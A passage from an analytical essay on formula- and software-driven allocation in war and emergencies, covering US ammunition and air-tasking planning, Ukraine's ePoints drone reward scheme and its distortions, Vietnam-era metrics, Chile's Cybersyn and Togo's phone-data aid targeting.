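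Maven already holds the target plans that the forecast needs. Under the CSET proposal, it would also take in live stock reports and maintain an up-to-date draft order that a commander could review and send at any time. With a live map of routes and threats, it could produce a delivery plan in minutes. Army teams are working on digital stock reports and route maps, but the CSET proposal states that the tools it proposes do not exist. The gains are projections based on Maven's record in targeting and on what parcel companies do.

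Most of the work in these four steps is staff planning, done by chasing and reconciling figures by voice, email and chat. Coordinating with the commanders along the road is closer to administrative clearance. Nobody debates what the ammunition is for. Better software could shorten the planning a great deal but the clearance only somewhat, since a commander may have a good reason to keep a convoy off his road.

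The steps also don't include deciding which battery gets less than it needs in a shortage. A colonel writing the order by hand has to notice the shortage and choose, but a commander who approves an automatic draft may not realise that he is also approving a rationing rule.

### The 72-hour air plan

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also examine the joint air tasking cycle, in which US forces plan each day's air strikes. This is closer to combat than to supply, but one stage divides scarce aircraft, crews, weapons and refuelling tankers among missions, and the authors regard that as mathematically the same problem as delivering ammunition. The standard timetable counts down to the start of the day's flying:

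| Stage | Hours before flying | Length in hours | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | 12 | Turn the commander's guidance into a directive |
| Target development | 60 to 36 | 24 | Nominate and rank targets |
| Weaponeering and allocation | 48 to 18 | 30 | Choose weapons, then assign aircraft, crews and tankers |
| Order production | 18 to 12 | 6 | Write and send out detailed orders |
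| Execution | from 0 | 24 | Fly the missions |

A sixth stage, assessing the results, goes on all the time.

The second and third stages overlap by 12 hours, so adding up the lengths of the stages overstates the time they take. The first four lengths total 72 hours only because another 12 hours happen to pass between the orders going out and the first flights. According to the paper, its tool would speed up steps that take 60 of the 72 hours, which is the sum of the lengths of the three stages after guidance. But those stages take only 48 hours by the clock, from 60 hours before flying to 12 hours before.

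Setting objectives takes 12 hours, and the cycle would still take 60 hours if commanders skipped that step. Those 12 hours are planning inside a military headquarters, so the timetable contains no parliamentary or cabinet debate that a government could cut.

The timetable for planning air strikes dates from the Vietnam War, and a 2024 Air Force manual still uses it. The target list closes 36 hours before the aircraft fly. To add a target after that, planners have to take an aircraft from another mission, find it a tanker and perhaps an escort, and then rework the missions they took these from. A few aircraft are kept in reserve for unexpected targets, but not enough to strike dozens more. By one first-hand account, the timetable repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when he wanted to strike a few dozen known targets sooner than planned.

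There is a good case for using software in allocation, which now takes 12 to 18 hours, an estimate the paper takes from a 2005 dissertation by three Air Force officers. According to the paper, a program could produce a draft in minutes, and the stage might take a few hours with review and corrections. Writing the orders would be almost automatic apart from the checking. The paper would leave the choice of weapons to experienced people, and it suggests reconsidering the 72-hour rule but doesn't propose a new total.

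A shared system might also prevent some deaths. Planners at different headquarters often keep the target list in separate spreadsheets and slides, and an old copy may still include a site that has since moved to the no-strike list. But the authors warn that leaders who see a faster process may allow too little time, and too few people, for the judgements people still have to make. Staff who believe the system has already checked everything may also stop checking for themselves.

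The authors expect data to be a bigger obstacle than programming. In their example, a target requires four missiles of a type that only qualified pilots may use. A squadron has two suitable aircraft, each able to carry two of the missiles, and two available pilots. The squadron records whether those pilots are qualified, but unless someone has entered this in the shared system, a planner has to telephone and ask. Hayek thought central planners would miss this kind of local knowledge, although here the squadron has written it down.

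The units that own such records are often reluctant to share them, because outsiders may misread the figures or find errors in them. The authors think these worries are reasonable but want the owners to help fix the problems rather than keep the data to themselves. They hope that a January 2026 order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, which tells every part of the department to open up its data, will help. A Pentagon review had called for common data standards twenty years earlier. Since then the department has become much better at sharing intelligence and unit locations, but has made relatively little progress with data on ammunition stocks, trucks and drivers. That history is a reason to doubt that another order will be enough.

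### What American forces are trying now

American officials mostly describe these tools as advisory. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon looks to AI, other tech to help tackle contested logistics challenges* (2026) reports conference remarks by Robert Mantz, who oversees Pentagon research on contested logistics, meaning supply under attack. He said AI should give a commander the data to decide whether there are enough supplies for the next move. He was more willing to automate delivery, calling it "absolutely critical" to have boats and aircraft that can carry supplies without a crew.

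Hlad (2026), in *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?*, reports that the Marines are testing a "logistics decision engine" that would cover a whole theatre. The Pacific is a good place for such a test, because the distances are enormous and a wrong guess about what an island needs can take weeks to correct. The Marines' decision to test the engine is evidence only that they think it worth trying. To measure its effect, they would have to compare deliveries planned with it against deliveries planned without it.

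An ammunition tool would have to exchange data with Next Generation Command and Control, the Army's programme to modernise the software its headquarters use. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention the programme for that reason and report no trial results.

The software company DEFCON AI announced that it had delivered ARTIV, a program for planning airlift, to the Air Force's Air Mobility Command, according to Defense and Munitions' *DEFCON AI delivers ARTIV to Air Force*. The company says that ARTIV lets planners design efficient transport networks that can withstand disruption, and that it delivered the program on budget. These are a vendor's claims, and delivery on budget is not evidence that the software helps cargo arrive on time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list ARTIV among seven digital tools for the Air Force, and as far as they know, the only one that runs on live data in the centres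 that direct air operations is a planning suite called KRADOS. ARTIV may still be useful elsewhere in Air Mobility Command.

Daws (2026), in *U.S. TRANSCOM deploys randomised AI to secure military logistics*, reports that Transportation Command, which moves American forces and supplies around the world, is using randomised planning to protect its distribution networks against disruption. An ordinary optimiser generally gives the same answer whenever it gets the same figures, so an enemy who can estimate the figures can work out the plan and lie in wait. Random choices make the plan harder to predict, although they will often miss the best one.

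Suppose the governor of the besieged region sends one convoy a day. It can deliver 10 loads by the river road or 8 by the steeper hill road. The enemy has one ambush party, which must choose a road in advance and destroys any convoy it meets. An optimiser that doesn't account for the ambush party picks the river road every day, and once the enemy notices, no convoy gets through.

Now let the governor pick the river road at random with probability *p*. If the ambush is on the river road, the average delivery is 8(1 − *p*) loads. If it is on the hill road, the average is 10*p*. The enemy will choose whichever is lower, so the governor does best by making the two equal:

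8(1 − *p*) = 10*p*, so *p* = 4/9.

On average about 4.4 loads a day then arrive, wherever the enemy waits. The governor uses the worse road slightly more often than the better one, because the enemy has more to gain by watching the better one. (Tossing a coin would guarantee only 4 loads.)

When there is no ambush, the same policy delivers about 8.9 loads a day instead of 10, so the governor gives up 11 per cent of her deliveries to be unpredictable. That loss is not worth accepting in peacetime, and randomising does not help if scouts can see the convoy leave and the ambush party has time to change roads. The arithmetic is a good reason for a command with enemies to randomise, but only figures for real cargo could show how much Transportation Command has gained by it.

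### China's joint logistics

China's Joint Logistic Support Force, founded in 2016, supplies all the country's armed services. It runs depots and regional support centres and combines data from military units, bases and civilian contractors into plans that cover several theatres. The Strategist's *China's military AI logistics* (2026) describes AI tools that forecast demand, choose routes, allocate supplies and predict equipment breakdowns, as well as a sensor network that tracks military fuel in real time. Chinese forces have tested similar networks, along with cargo drones and tracked robots, during exercises in plateau, border and coastal regions.

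These tests provide evidence only from exercises. China has not fought a war since it set up the force, so nobody has seen how the system performs under attack. The Strategist reports that the scheduling tools are meant to get supplies to units sooner after they request them, but gives no figure for the time saved.

Much of the system depends on civilian companies for transport, data platforms and technology, and military planners treat the national freight network as an extension of their own. This gives them far more capacity than the military could afford on its own. It also means that in a war over Taiwan, which Chinese planners have long had in mind, an enemy could slow the army's supplies by damaging commercial ports or communications, or by corrupting the data that companies send to the planners.

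Better forecasting could also create a weakness. The Strategist notes that it lets planners manage stocks more precisely, and in practice that can mean holding less. Suppose a depot uses 10 loads of fuel a day and receives 20 every second day. A manager who trusts the schedule may hold only 20 loads after each delivery, while a more cautious one holds 50. In peacetime, an auditor would praise the first manager for holding less. But if missiles close the road for four days just after a delivery, the first manager's depot runs out after two days, while the second's still has a day's fuel when the road reopens.

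American planners, by contrast, often accept higher costs in peacetime. They spread out their stocks, harden military communications, and try to rely less on commercial networks near the front. They still need commercial software. At the conference that DefenseScoop covered, Shannon Judd of Amazon's cloud-computing business said that people who designed systems thirty years ago assumed a working network and reliable GPS. Her company is developing tools that keep working when the connection is poor. Judd was promoting her company's products, but the requirement is real, since a depot can make little use of a central planning program it cannot reach.

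### Parcels and convoys

CSET's Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think their projections are realistic mainly because FedEx, UPS and Amazon already assign packages to vehicles every day and rework the plan when urgent ones come in. Pigaty (2003), in *The DARPA advanced logistics project*, also pointed to FedEx and UPS, and expected the next generation of logistics products to be powerful information systems working on huge databases. If algorithms had been the main obstacle, more than twenty years of faster computers would probably have removed it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's explanation is that a parcel company knows where its vehicles, goods and workers are, and the American military often does not.

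The political scientist Jon Lindsay offers a less hopeful explanation in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). He argues that AI makes prediction easier, but that to be useful it also needs plenty of data resembling the situation it will face and people who can agree on what they want. Commerce can often supply both because it rests on stable institutions, such as technical standards and enforceable contracts. In war, the enemy tries to make past data misleading, and a government's own ministries may disagree about what matters most.

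Lindsay tests this argument against eight conditions that Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell drew up for tasks suited to machine learning. One is that the thing being learned should not change quickly. A front line can move overnight, much faster than parcel deliveries change with the seasons. Lindsay points out that if AI speeds up war, as many people expect, it will undermine a condition it depends on. Another condition is that nobody requires a detailed explanation of the decision, but commanders demand reasons from their staff and sometimes have to justify themselves at a court martial. War better fits a third condition, tolerance for error, because most commanders accept some mistakes, though not in a hostage rescue.

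He considers military logistics among the more promising areas for automation, because standards and procedures protect much of it from the disruption of battle. But he expects even routine military work to need constant human judgement, and thinks teams of people and machines are more realistic than full automation.

Lindsay is right that the parcel analogy fails, but it fails more for some tasks than for others. Counting shells in a depot is much like counting parcels in a warehouse, but forecasting how many shells a battery will fire and choosing a safe road both depend partly on the enemy. Much of his argument also concerns systems that learn from past cases, whereas a route optimiser mostly needs correct facts about current conditions. Language models can supply some of those facts, such as the driver's warning about the bridge, but they cannot reliably predict what the enemy will do.

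The analogy with commercial delivery should therefore work best far from the enemy. A shipment from a factory to a home port resembles ordinary freight, but the last few miles to a gun under fire are the most difficult part of the journey and have no commercial model to copy. The boundary between the two is less clear than it was, because missiles and cyberattacks can reach ports and warehouses that used to be safe. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that UPS does not deliver under fire or across open country, and say that the Army is paying for research on routing in those conditions.

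Supply automation allows more time to correct mistakes than other kinds of military automation. Lindsay revives the arguments of David Parnas, a computer scientist who in the 1980s resigned from a panel advising on the software for President Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas observed that military software becomes reliable only through repairs in the field. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam people left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers. Missile defence software could not have been repaired this way during a war, because the whole war might last between 30 and 90 minutes.

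A supply campaign lasts weeks or months, so an army can fix a bad route table after losing its first convoy, if someone nearby has the skill and permission. Brent Ingraham, the US Army's head of acquisition and logistics, told the same June conference that a soldier who can rewrite software on the spot is probably now as important as one who can turn a wrench.

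## What happens when a points formula decides which units get weapons?

The American tools described so far mostly draft a plan for an officer to approve. Ukraine has gone further with part of its drone supply. Under its ePoints programme, officially called Army of Drones: Bonus, combat units earn points for results they can prove and spend them on equipment. Officials decide how many points each kind of result earns, but nobody decides how many drones a particular brigade gets, because that depends on its score. This is delegated execution in the sense used earlier. Units now get equipment they have chosen themselves, and some have also started hunting whatever earns the most points.

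### From video to drone

The programme began as a trial in August 2024 and took its present form a year later:

1. A crew hits a target, or completes a reconnaissance, supply or evacuation mission. For a hit, its unit uploads video to Delta, the military's battlefield information system.
2. Analysts in Kyiv watch the footage and decide whether the crew hit the target, destroyed it or did neither.
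3. The unit's account receives points according to the current price list.
4. The unit chooses equipment on Brave1 Market, a state-run online shop, and orders it from the manufacturer. The state pays and handles delivery through its purchasing system, DOT-Chain Defence.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*, calls the ordering process "simple and fully digital". Software keeps the accounts and passes on the orders, but people judge the evidence, set the prices and choose the equipment. In *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment were supplied* (2026), the ministry counted more than 151,200 targets hit in March, or almost 4,900 a day. If each hit takes five minutes to judge, that is a full day's work for about 50 analysts on eight-hour shifts.

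Units use points to get extra equipment and still receive ordinary central supplies. In many units, only about a fifth of drones came from the programme in mid-2025, according to *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025), an opinion article that quotes several serving soldiers.

The programme has grown quickly since then. In April 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported that units had ordered equipment worth 14 billion hryvnias since January and received more than 181,000 items. In June it reported that over 400 units had ordered more than 500,000 drones in just under a year and spent points worth over 33 billion hryvnias. By August the first year's orders had reached $1 billion and units had received about 500,000 items of all kinds, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (2026).

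*Military has ordered over 590,000 UAVs through Brave1 Market* (2026) gives a newer and larger figure, the ministry's count for the first nine months of 2026. This figure is harder to use because units can also buy through the market with money, so points may not have paid for all of those drones. All these totals are government counts of orders and deliveries. As Mölling observes in *Kampfdrohnen per Klick*, a German analysis of the market, delivering more drones does not prove that the army fights better.

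### Setting priorities by price

At first, killing a Russian infantryman earned a unit 2 points, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, or 3, according to Shevko. Destroying a tank earned 40, so some drone teams chased armoured vehicles and ignored infantry who were getting dangerously close. The General Staff intervened, and after a heated meeting between the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, and leading drone commanders, the reward for killing an infantryman rose to 6 points. A tank had been worth 20 infantrymen at 2 points each, and was now worth fewer than 7.

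Officials have changed the list many times since. The main dated changes are these:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Double points for hitting Russian personnel |
| March 2026 | Points for snipers, mobile air-defence crews and army aviation, and a bonus for new ways of using unmanned systems |
| April 2026 | Drone operators worth twice as much as infantrymen |
| December 2026 | Jet-powered attack drones worth five times as much as the older propeller-driven kind |

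The Ministry of Defence announced all three of the 2026 changes. It said in *Updated e-Points system* that the innovation bonus would help it find and spread good tactics. The December increase should encourage units to adopt high-speed interceptor drones and automatic gun turrets, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Defence Ministry incentivizes troops to destroy Geran drones*.

Ukraine classifies the full list of point values, and the published figures do not always agree. In 2025 a battalion commander told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Drone units competition awards e-points for the most kills*) that the value of a tank had fallen to 8 points and that a drone pilot was worth 25. That same year Shevko quoted another officer, Oleksandr Karpiuk, complaining that a skilled drone operator earned only 3.2 points and an infantryman up to 12.

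These point values work like the weight *w* in the governor's truck problem, except that the officials who set them know they are setting priorities. The officials can also change the values without writing new orders for 400 units. *Killing For Points On Ukraine's Front Line* (2025), an AFP report on NDTV, says the programme's coordinators can easily raise a target's point value to match the threats in different areas of the front.

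Point values seem to change what soldiers aim at. "You get the most points for infantry, so everyone is focusing on destroying manpower," a 22-year-old drone pilot told AFP. It is harder to tell how much they change the results. In April 2026 the ministry credited higher infantry points with "measurable improvements" and reported a record 35,300 Russian troops killed or seriously wounded in March. But infantry points doubled just as Russia was relying more on small infantry groups, which gave crews more infantry to hit. Russian losses also tend to rise in autumn and winter, when there is less foliage to hide in, according to *Ukraine turns war into a video game*, a 2026 Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Comparing the months before and after the change cannot separate these causes.

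### Faster supply, for units that score

Soldiers who like the programme mostly say that it replaces what they lose. Front-line units use up attack drones very quickly, and a soldier from the 108th Territorial Defence Brigade told the BBC that points are a way to make up for this. Units can also choose equipment that suits their own stretch of front, which they know better than officials in Kyiv do.

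The evidence on delivery speed is mixed. In mid-2025 Captain Oksana Rubanyak, who commands a drone company, complained of six-month waits for equipment her unit had already earned. A year later, *Військові замовили техніки на $1 млрд за єБали* gave the ministry's figure of seven days on average for items in stock. Delivery has probably improved, but the two figures are not comparable because one is an official average for items in stock and the other is one commander's worst experience.

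*State owes manufacturers hundreds of millions of hryvnias for "E-points"* (2026) reports a complaint by Ihor Fedirko, who heads an association of arms makers, that payments had then stalled. Under a budget law passed in June 2026, a parliamentary committee must approve the general purposes for which the ministry spends certain tax revenue, including the revenue that pays for ePoints, but the law sets no deadline for the committee. Manufacturers had delivered goods ordered through the automated system but could not get paid while approval was pending, and some small firms were struggling to pay wages. A deadline would have fixed much of the problem without removing parliament's control.

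Supporters also hope that a formula will reduce patronage, because a commander with no friends in Kyiv can still earn drones. This is plausible, and the public ranking of units lets rivals notice odd results. But outsiders cannot check a secret list of point values for favouritism, and whoever sets the values can favour units that fight in a certain way.

The most common complaint about fairness is that strong units get stronger. Denys, a pilot in the 152nd Jaeger Brigade, told Shevko that the programme is like football's Premier League, where a team without the starting equipment never catches up. Mykhailo Fedorov, who ran the programme as digital minister and is now defence minister, describes the same effect with approval. The Independent quotes him as saying, "The more infantry you kill, the more drones you get to kill more infantry."

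A simple model helps to show when Denys is right. Suppose a unit uses up all its drones every month, receives *c* new ones from central supply, and earns *r* more for every drone it flies. If it has *N* drones this month, next month it will have:

*c* + *rN*

When *r* is less than 1, the unit's stock settles at *c*/(1 − *r*). With 80 drones from central supply and *r* at 0.2, it settles at 100. A fifth of those come from points, as in many real units in 2025. If one such unit starts with 200 drones and another with 100, the gap between them shrinks from 100 drones to 20 after one month and to 4 after two. So a head start does not last if both units get the same central supply and earn points equally easily.

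Some units can often earn points more easily than others. A unit on a busy front might have an *r* of 0.5 and settle at 160 drones, while a unit with no spare drone to film its hits earns nothing and stays at 80. An officer of the Khartiia brigade pointed out in 2025 that there are more targets where Russia attacks more. A low score therefore does not show that a unit fights badly or needs fewer drones. A quiet sector can also become busy before its defenders have had a chance to earn any points.

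Central supply therefore works like a protected minimum, and the programme is much less fair if that supply is poor. Yurii Butusov, a drone company commander in the Khartiia corps, said in 2026 that the number of drones reaching the troops was negligible. Mölling reports that in June the ministry announced a trial of guaranteed monthly deliveries based on each unit's tasks and the intensity of the fighting, with a reserve for extra needs. The trial is a sensible response, and by announcing it the ministry in effect admitted that points are a poor measure of need.

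Vitaliy Deynega, who founded the military charity Return Alive, compares the programme to a financial pyramid in dev.ua's *With the weight of ePoints*, because units may earn more points than the state has drones to give them. If officials double the points for infantry without buying more drones, units that hunt infantry get a larger share of the same stock, and everyone else waits or gets less.

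### Killing as a competition

Competition for points has side effects. Dymytro, a soldier, told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some deliberately attacked vehicles that were already disabled. Shevko reports that some units kept intelligence from their neighbours or moved drones out of quiet sectors, leaving positions exposed. Colonel Yurii Fedorenko, who commands a drone regiment, blames a minority of selfish commanders rather than the programme. He describes two units that destroyed three vehicles together, after which each commander insisted that the other take the credit for a disputed one.

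Awarding points to each unit separately gives units more to gain from acting selfishly, although Fedorenko may be right about most commanders. The army could reduce the temptation by splitting the points when two units work together.

Dymytro also objects to the whole idea, which he calls the result of a "twisted mental habit of turning everything into profit", even death, so changing the point values wouldn't answer his objection. The values don't always favour killing. One of the analysts in Kyiv told the BBC that capturing a soldier earns ten times as many points as killing him, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners. Pilots also don't necessarily experience the work as a game. The pilot who told AFP about infantry points had followed one Russian for weeks and heard details of the man's life over the radio. He said that after killing the man, "My soul felt a bit empty."

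### What the camera misses

To earn points for a hit, a unit normally needs two videos, one from the attacking drone and one from a second drone that shows the result. The attacking drone's video may cut out before impact, and the second drone may be busy directing artillery. A member of the 411th drone regiment told Shevko that his crews fly missions 10 or 15 kilometres behind Russian lines that do not count because nobody can confirm them.

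Suppose that destroying a supply truck far behind the front does as much good as killing three infantrymen, so the ministry awards 36 points for a truck and 12 for an infantryman. Crews earn points only for hits they can prove, and they can prove nine in ten hits on infantrymen at the front but only one in ten hits on trucks. On average, a hit on an infantryman then earns 10.8 points and a hit on a truck earns 3.6. Crews earn three times as much for doing a third as much good, even though the ministry's point values correctly reflect the good each hit does. To make the two equally rewarding, the ministry would have to award 108 points for a truck.

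In early 2026, Ukrainian officers argued over whether something like this was happening, as Gusiev recounts in *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering*. Ryan O'Leary, an American who had commanded a company in Ukraine's 59th brigade, said that points for infantry were drawing drones away from Russian vehicles, launch sites and communications 20 to 40 kilometres behind the front. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, confirmed that his units struck at an average depth of only 1.44 kilometres. Infantry made up 39 per cent of their targets, against a planned 30 per cent.

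Brovdi said the reason was that the corps commanders all ask him for strikes on infantry and he has too few crews. Karpiuk, who serves in the same brigade, thought O'Leary was essentially right but added that Russian jamming now stops most ordinary drones from reaching the rear. Either cause could produce shallow strikes even without a points system. The dispute suggests that officials would have trouble noticing if the price list had distorted the campaign, though it does not prove that any distortion occurred.

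Some valuable work leaves nothing to film. Deynega notes that nobody gets points for holding the town of Pokrovsk or stopping the Russians from going around it. dev.ua's *The Ministry of Defense will expand the "E-points" program* reports that the ministry has added points for reconnaissance, supply and evacuation, and plans to include front-line infantry later. But the ministry probably could not score readiness that deterred an attack.

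### Hamlets and body counts

The US strategy of attrition in Vietnam depended on reaching a "crossover point", at which the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the south, lost more people through death and defection than they recruited. Body counts were supposed to track progress toward that point. President Zelensky followed the same reasoning in January 2026 when he announced the aim of inflicting about 50,000 Russian losses a month, which would be more than Russia could replace.

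The American figures were unreliable. War on the Rocks says that platoons collected body counts haphazardly and that headquarters was fairly realistic about their accuracy. Pressure from above made honest reporting harder. *The War in Numbers* recounts that in the early 1960s Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and General Paul Harkins pressed for favourable statistics. In October 1963 State Department analysts used the sort of figures McNamara trusted to show that the war was going badly. He was furious and asked the Secretary of State to make sure it never happened again.

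*The Trouble With Vietnam*, in The Harvard Crimson, quotes a March 1968 letter in which the officer in charge of official estimates of enemy strength described his work to his wife. He wrote, "We started with the answer," and said they then tried figures until the machine would accept them.

The Hamlet Evaluation System measured the government's control of the countryside. In the version that economists have studied most closely, a computer combined the answers to 169 questions about a hamlet's security, politics and economy into a score from 1 (very insecure) to 5 (very secure), then rounded the score to a whole number before printing it. Air Force planners used the printed score, among other things, to choose where to bomb.

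Dell and Querubin (2017) later used the rounding to measure the effects of the bombing in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*. A hamlet scoring 2.49 was rounded to 2 and one scoring 2.51 to 3, although they were almost identical. Hamlets just below a cutoff were significantly more likely to be bombed than those just above it. Comparing the two groups let the economists separate the effects of bombing from the effects of already being in a dangerous place.

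They found that bombing helped the insurgents. Going from no bombing to the average amount raised the chance that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, compared with a sample average of 38 per cent. It also made the local government 25 points less likely to collect taxes. The damage then lowered the next quarter's security score, which made further bombing more likely. This could happen even if every answer to the 169 questions was true, because the planners responded to a low score with bombing that lowered it further.

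### Goodhart's law and the second video

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns in monetary policy tend to break down once the authorities rely on them for control. People now use Goodhart's law more broadly to mean that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A count of destroyed tanks may be a fair guide to a unit's skill until the unit's supply of drones depends on it. The unit then has a reason to report tanks it did not destroy, and to destroy tanks when it should be doing something else.

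Video is a fairly good check on false reports. In December 2024 one brigade claimed more destroyed targets than Ukraine's best-known drone units. Butusov investigated the claim in *Destruction rating* and found that the brigade had fought very well but its records contained errors. The database counted some dead soldiers several times. It also listed two assault groups as killed and an armoured vehicle as destroyed, although the video showed otherwise. Kyiv deducted 300 points and let units check their neighbours' reports.

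Butusov had proposed such a ranking himself, so he had some motive to conclude that verification worked. But by his own account, the analysts missed the errors, at a time when the President's Office had taken over the distribution of drones and nobody was sure whom the verification team answered to. Neighbouring units noticed the errors because they knew the area and were competing for the same drones. The cross-checks are therefore a real improvement on Vietnam's body counts, but they depend on rival units as much as on cameras.

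Video does much less to address the other half of Goodhart's law. It can prove that a crew killed an infantryman, but not that the crew should have been hunting infantrymen that day. Stricter proof requirements can even make matters worse. In the truck example, a rule that halved the share of deep hits crews could prove would catch some false claims but also halve the reward for honest ones. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, argue more generally that armies that fight from digital data tend to leave out what they cannot measure and to confuse efficiency with achieving their aims.

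Outside analysts see the same gap in Ukraine between killing soldiers and achieving war aims. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment told the Washington Post that Russia cannot build up reserves at its present rate of losses, but that "just killing Russian infantry" will not win the war. Franz-Stefan Gady, another analyst, thought it reasonable to assume that Russia was losing more men than it recruited, but said its forces in Ukraine were not shrinking significantly.

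Officials can respond by changing the point values, as they did when drone crews ignored infantry. To do this well, they need evidence other than the points themselves, such as whether a position held or whether supplies reached the enemy. They could raise the points for a type of target in some sectors a month before others and compare what happened on the ground. Dell and Querubin, working decades after the bombing, had to rely on an accident of rounding for such a comparison. Ukraine could plan one during the war and use the results to set the next point values.

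## How have formulas shared out aid and medicine in civilian emergencies?

Civilian authorities have mostly used formulas in emergencies to decide who qualifies for money or treatment. In Togo, a machine-learning score identified more of the poorest phone users than geographic rules would have. At Stanford's hospital in California, a formula for allocating the first COVID-19 vaccines left out nearly all the junior doctors. Where help moved fast, the speed usually came from an existing list, payment network or set of telex machines and owed little to the formula.

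| Case | What was scarce | What the rule scored | What happened | How errors came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, 1972 | Trucks and fuel | Nothing; officials read messages and chose | Supplies kept moving, but food output seems to have gained nothing | An economist's study in 2026 |
| Togo, 2020 | Cash for the rural poor | Poverty, predicted from phone use | The score missed 53% of the poorest phone users; geographic rules would have missed 61–67% | The researchers' own survey |
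| Stanford, 2020 | First vaccine doses | Age, job and infections among staff | Seven of more than 1,300 resident doctors made the first list | The residents protested |
| US hospitals, 2020 | Relief money | Past revenue | Similar sums went to places with different needs | Researchers compared payments with need |
| US triage plans, 2020 | Ventilators | Organ failure | The score overstated Black patients' risk of death | Researchers tested it on old records |

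### Two thousand telex messages a day

In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile was taking over industries faster than it could learn to run them. Fernando Flores, a young engineer at the state development agency, asked the British management theorist Stafford Beer for help, and their project became known as Cybersyn. Medina's article *Project Cybersyn*, adapted from her history of the project, describes its four parts. Telex machines, which send typed messages over a network, would transmit daily figures from the factories to the only mainframe computer available to the project. Software called Cyberstride would look for unusual changes in the figures. Ministers would try out policies in an economic simulator, and officials would discuss the results in a futuristic control room.

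In October 1972 truck owners began a national strike intended to bring the economy to a halt. One official later recalled that the government had about 200 loyal trucks, while 40,000 truckers were on strike. The government used the telex network to learn which roads were open, track its trucks, and find out who was running short of fuel or raw materials. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. If they all went through the 20 machines in the industrial command centre, each machine handled one about every 14 minutes on average, which is slow enough for people to read the messages and decide what to do.

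*Project Cybersyn* (2022), Cosma Shalizi's notes on Medina's book, concludes that coordination during the strike did not use Cyberstride or the control room, and that telegrams would have worked as well. Telex's main advantage over the telephone was that it left a written record. Cyberstride eventually ran, but its results came too late to give early warning. The control room was unfinished during the strike, and its screens were for showing slides of charts that graphic designers drew by hand.

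Medina says the network helped the government survive. Shalizi points out that the strike ended with a political compromise that brought generals into Allende's cabinet, but he accepts that the telex gave the government time and a better bargaining position. The two accounts are compatible, and neither Medina nor Shalizi gives the computer much credit.

Edwards (2026), in *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, tries to measure the effect. The strike cut industrial output by roughly 9 per cent. Edwards used a model and monthly data for twenty sectors to estimate how far output in each should have fallen when the trucks stopped. The four sectors the government prioritised beat these predictions by an average of 17 index points. To test whether luck could explain this, he assigned the priority label at random many times and compared the resulting gaps between priority and other sectors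 with the actual gap. About one random assignment in ten produced a gap at least as large.

That evidence is suggestive at best. The protection was also concentrated in sectors with state-owned firms, simple supply chains and military help with distribution, so even if the effect is real, the telex may not have caused it. Food and beverages had priority too, and needed coordination most, but Edwards found no measurable protection there. Nobody at the time could have learned this from the telex messages, which recorded shortages but not what would have happened without the network.

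### Finding the poor by phone

Togo's government launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme, on 8 April 2020, about a month after the country's first COVID-19 cases. The programme was meant to help informal workers, such as street vendors and hairdressers, whom the lockdown had stopped from working. The government had no register of incomes, and its last census, in 2011, had not asked about wealth. But it had a voter roll, updated in late 2019, that listed people's homes and occupations. Voters in eligible areas and occupations could register from a basic mobile phone and receive $20 to $22.50 a month through it.

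The World Bank's *Prioritizing the poorest and most vulnerable in West Africa* (2021) counts 572,852 recipients by September 2020, about two-thirds of them women. This phase used no machine learning. The government could move quickly because it already had the roll and the phone companies could already send money.

The next phase was harder. With the charity GiveDirectly, the government wanted to pay the poorest people in the countryside, where a list of informal workers was little use. It had enough money for about 29 per cent of those who registered in the eligible areas. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe the system they helped to build:

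1. They took existing estimates of wealth, which other researchers had made from satellite images, for every square of Togo measuring 2.4 by 2.4 kilometres. From these they worked out the average wealth of each of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units. The programme covered the 100 poorest.
2. In September 2020, interviewers telephoned people who seemed to live in those cantons and asked about their households and possessions. The researchers turned the 8,915 usable interviews into estimates of how poor each person was.
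3. A program learned which patterns of phone use went with poverty. It had hundreds of measures to work with, including where people made calls, how much they called at night, and how they used mobile money.
4. The program then estimated the daily consumption of every subscriber, and the programme paid those who registered and whose estimates were low enough.

Selecting fewer recipients made each payment much larger. In the researchers' calculations, a budget of $4 million comes to about $26 each when divided equally among 154,238 registrants, and about $89 each when divided among 29 per cent of them. The researchers assumed that a dollar does more good the poorer its recipient is. On that assumption, every selection method they tried did more good than an equal split among all registrants, provided the number of recipients was well chosen.

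They then asked how many of the poorest 29 per cent each method would wrongly leave out. They did this for the actual rural programme and for an imaginary national one:

| Method | Missed, rural (%) | Missed, national (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phone data and machine learning | 53 | 50 |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (40 in the country) | 61 | 55 |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67 | 52 |
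| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68 | 60 |
| Informal workers, as in the first phase | 78 | 76 |
| Poorest occupations | 59 | 48 |
| Random choice | 70 | 71 |
| Register of household possessions | 70 | 46 |
| Register with a ten-question poverty score | no data | 40 |
| Register with a fuller household formula | no data | 37 |

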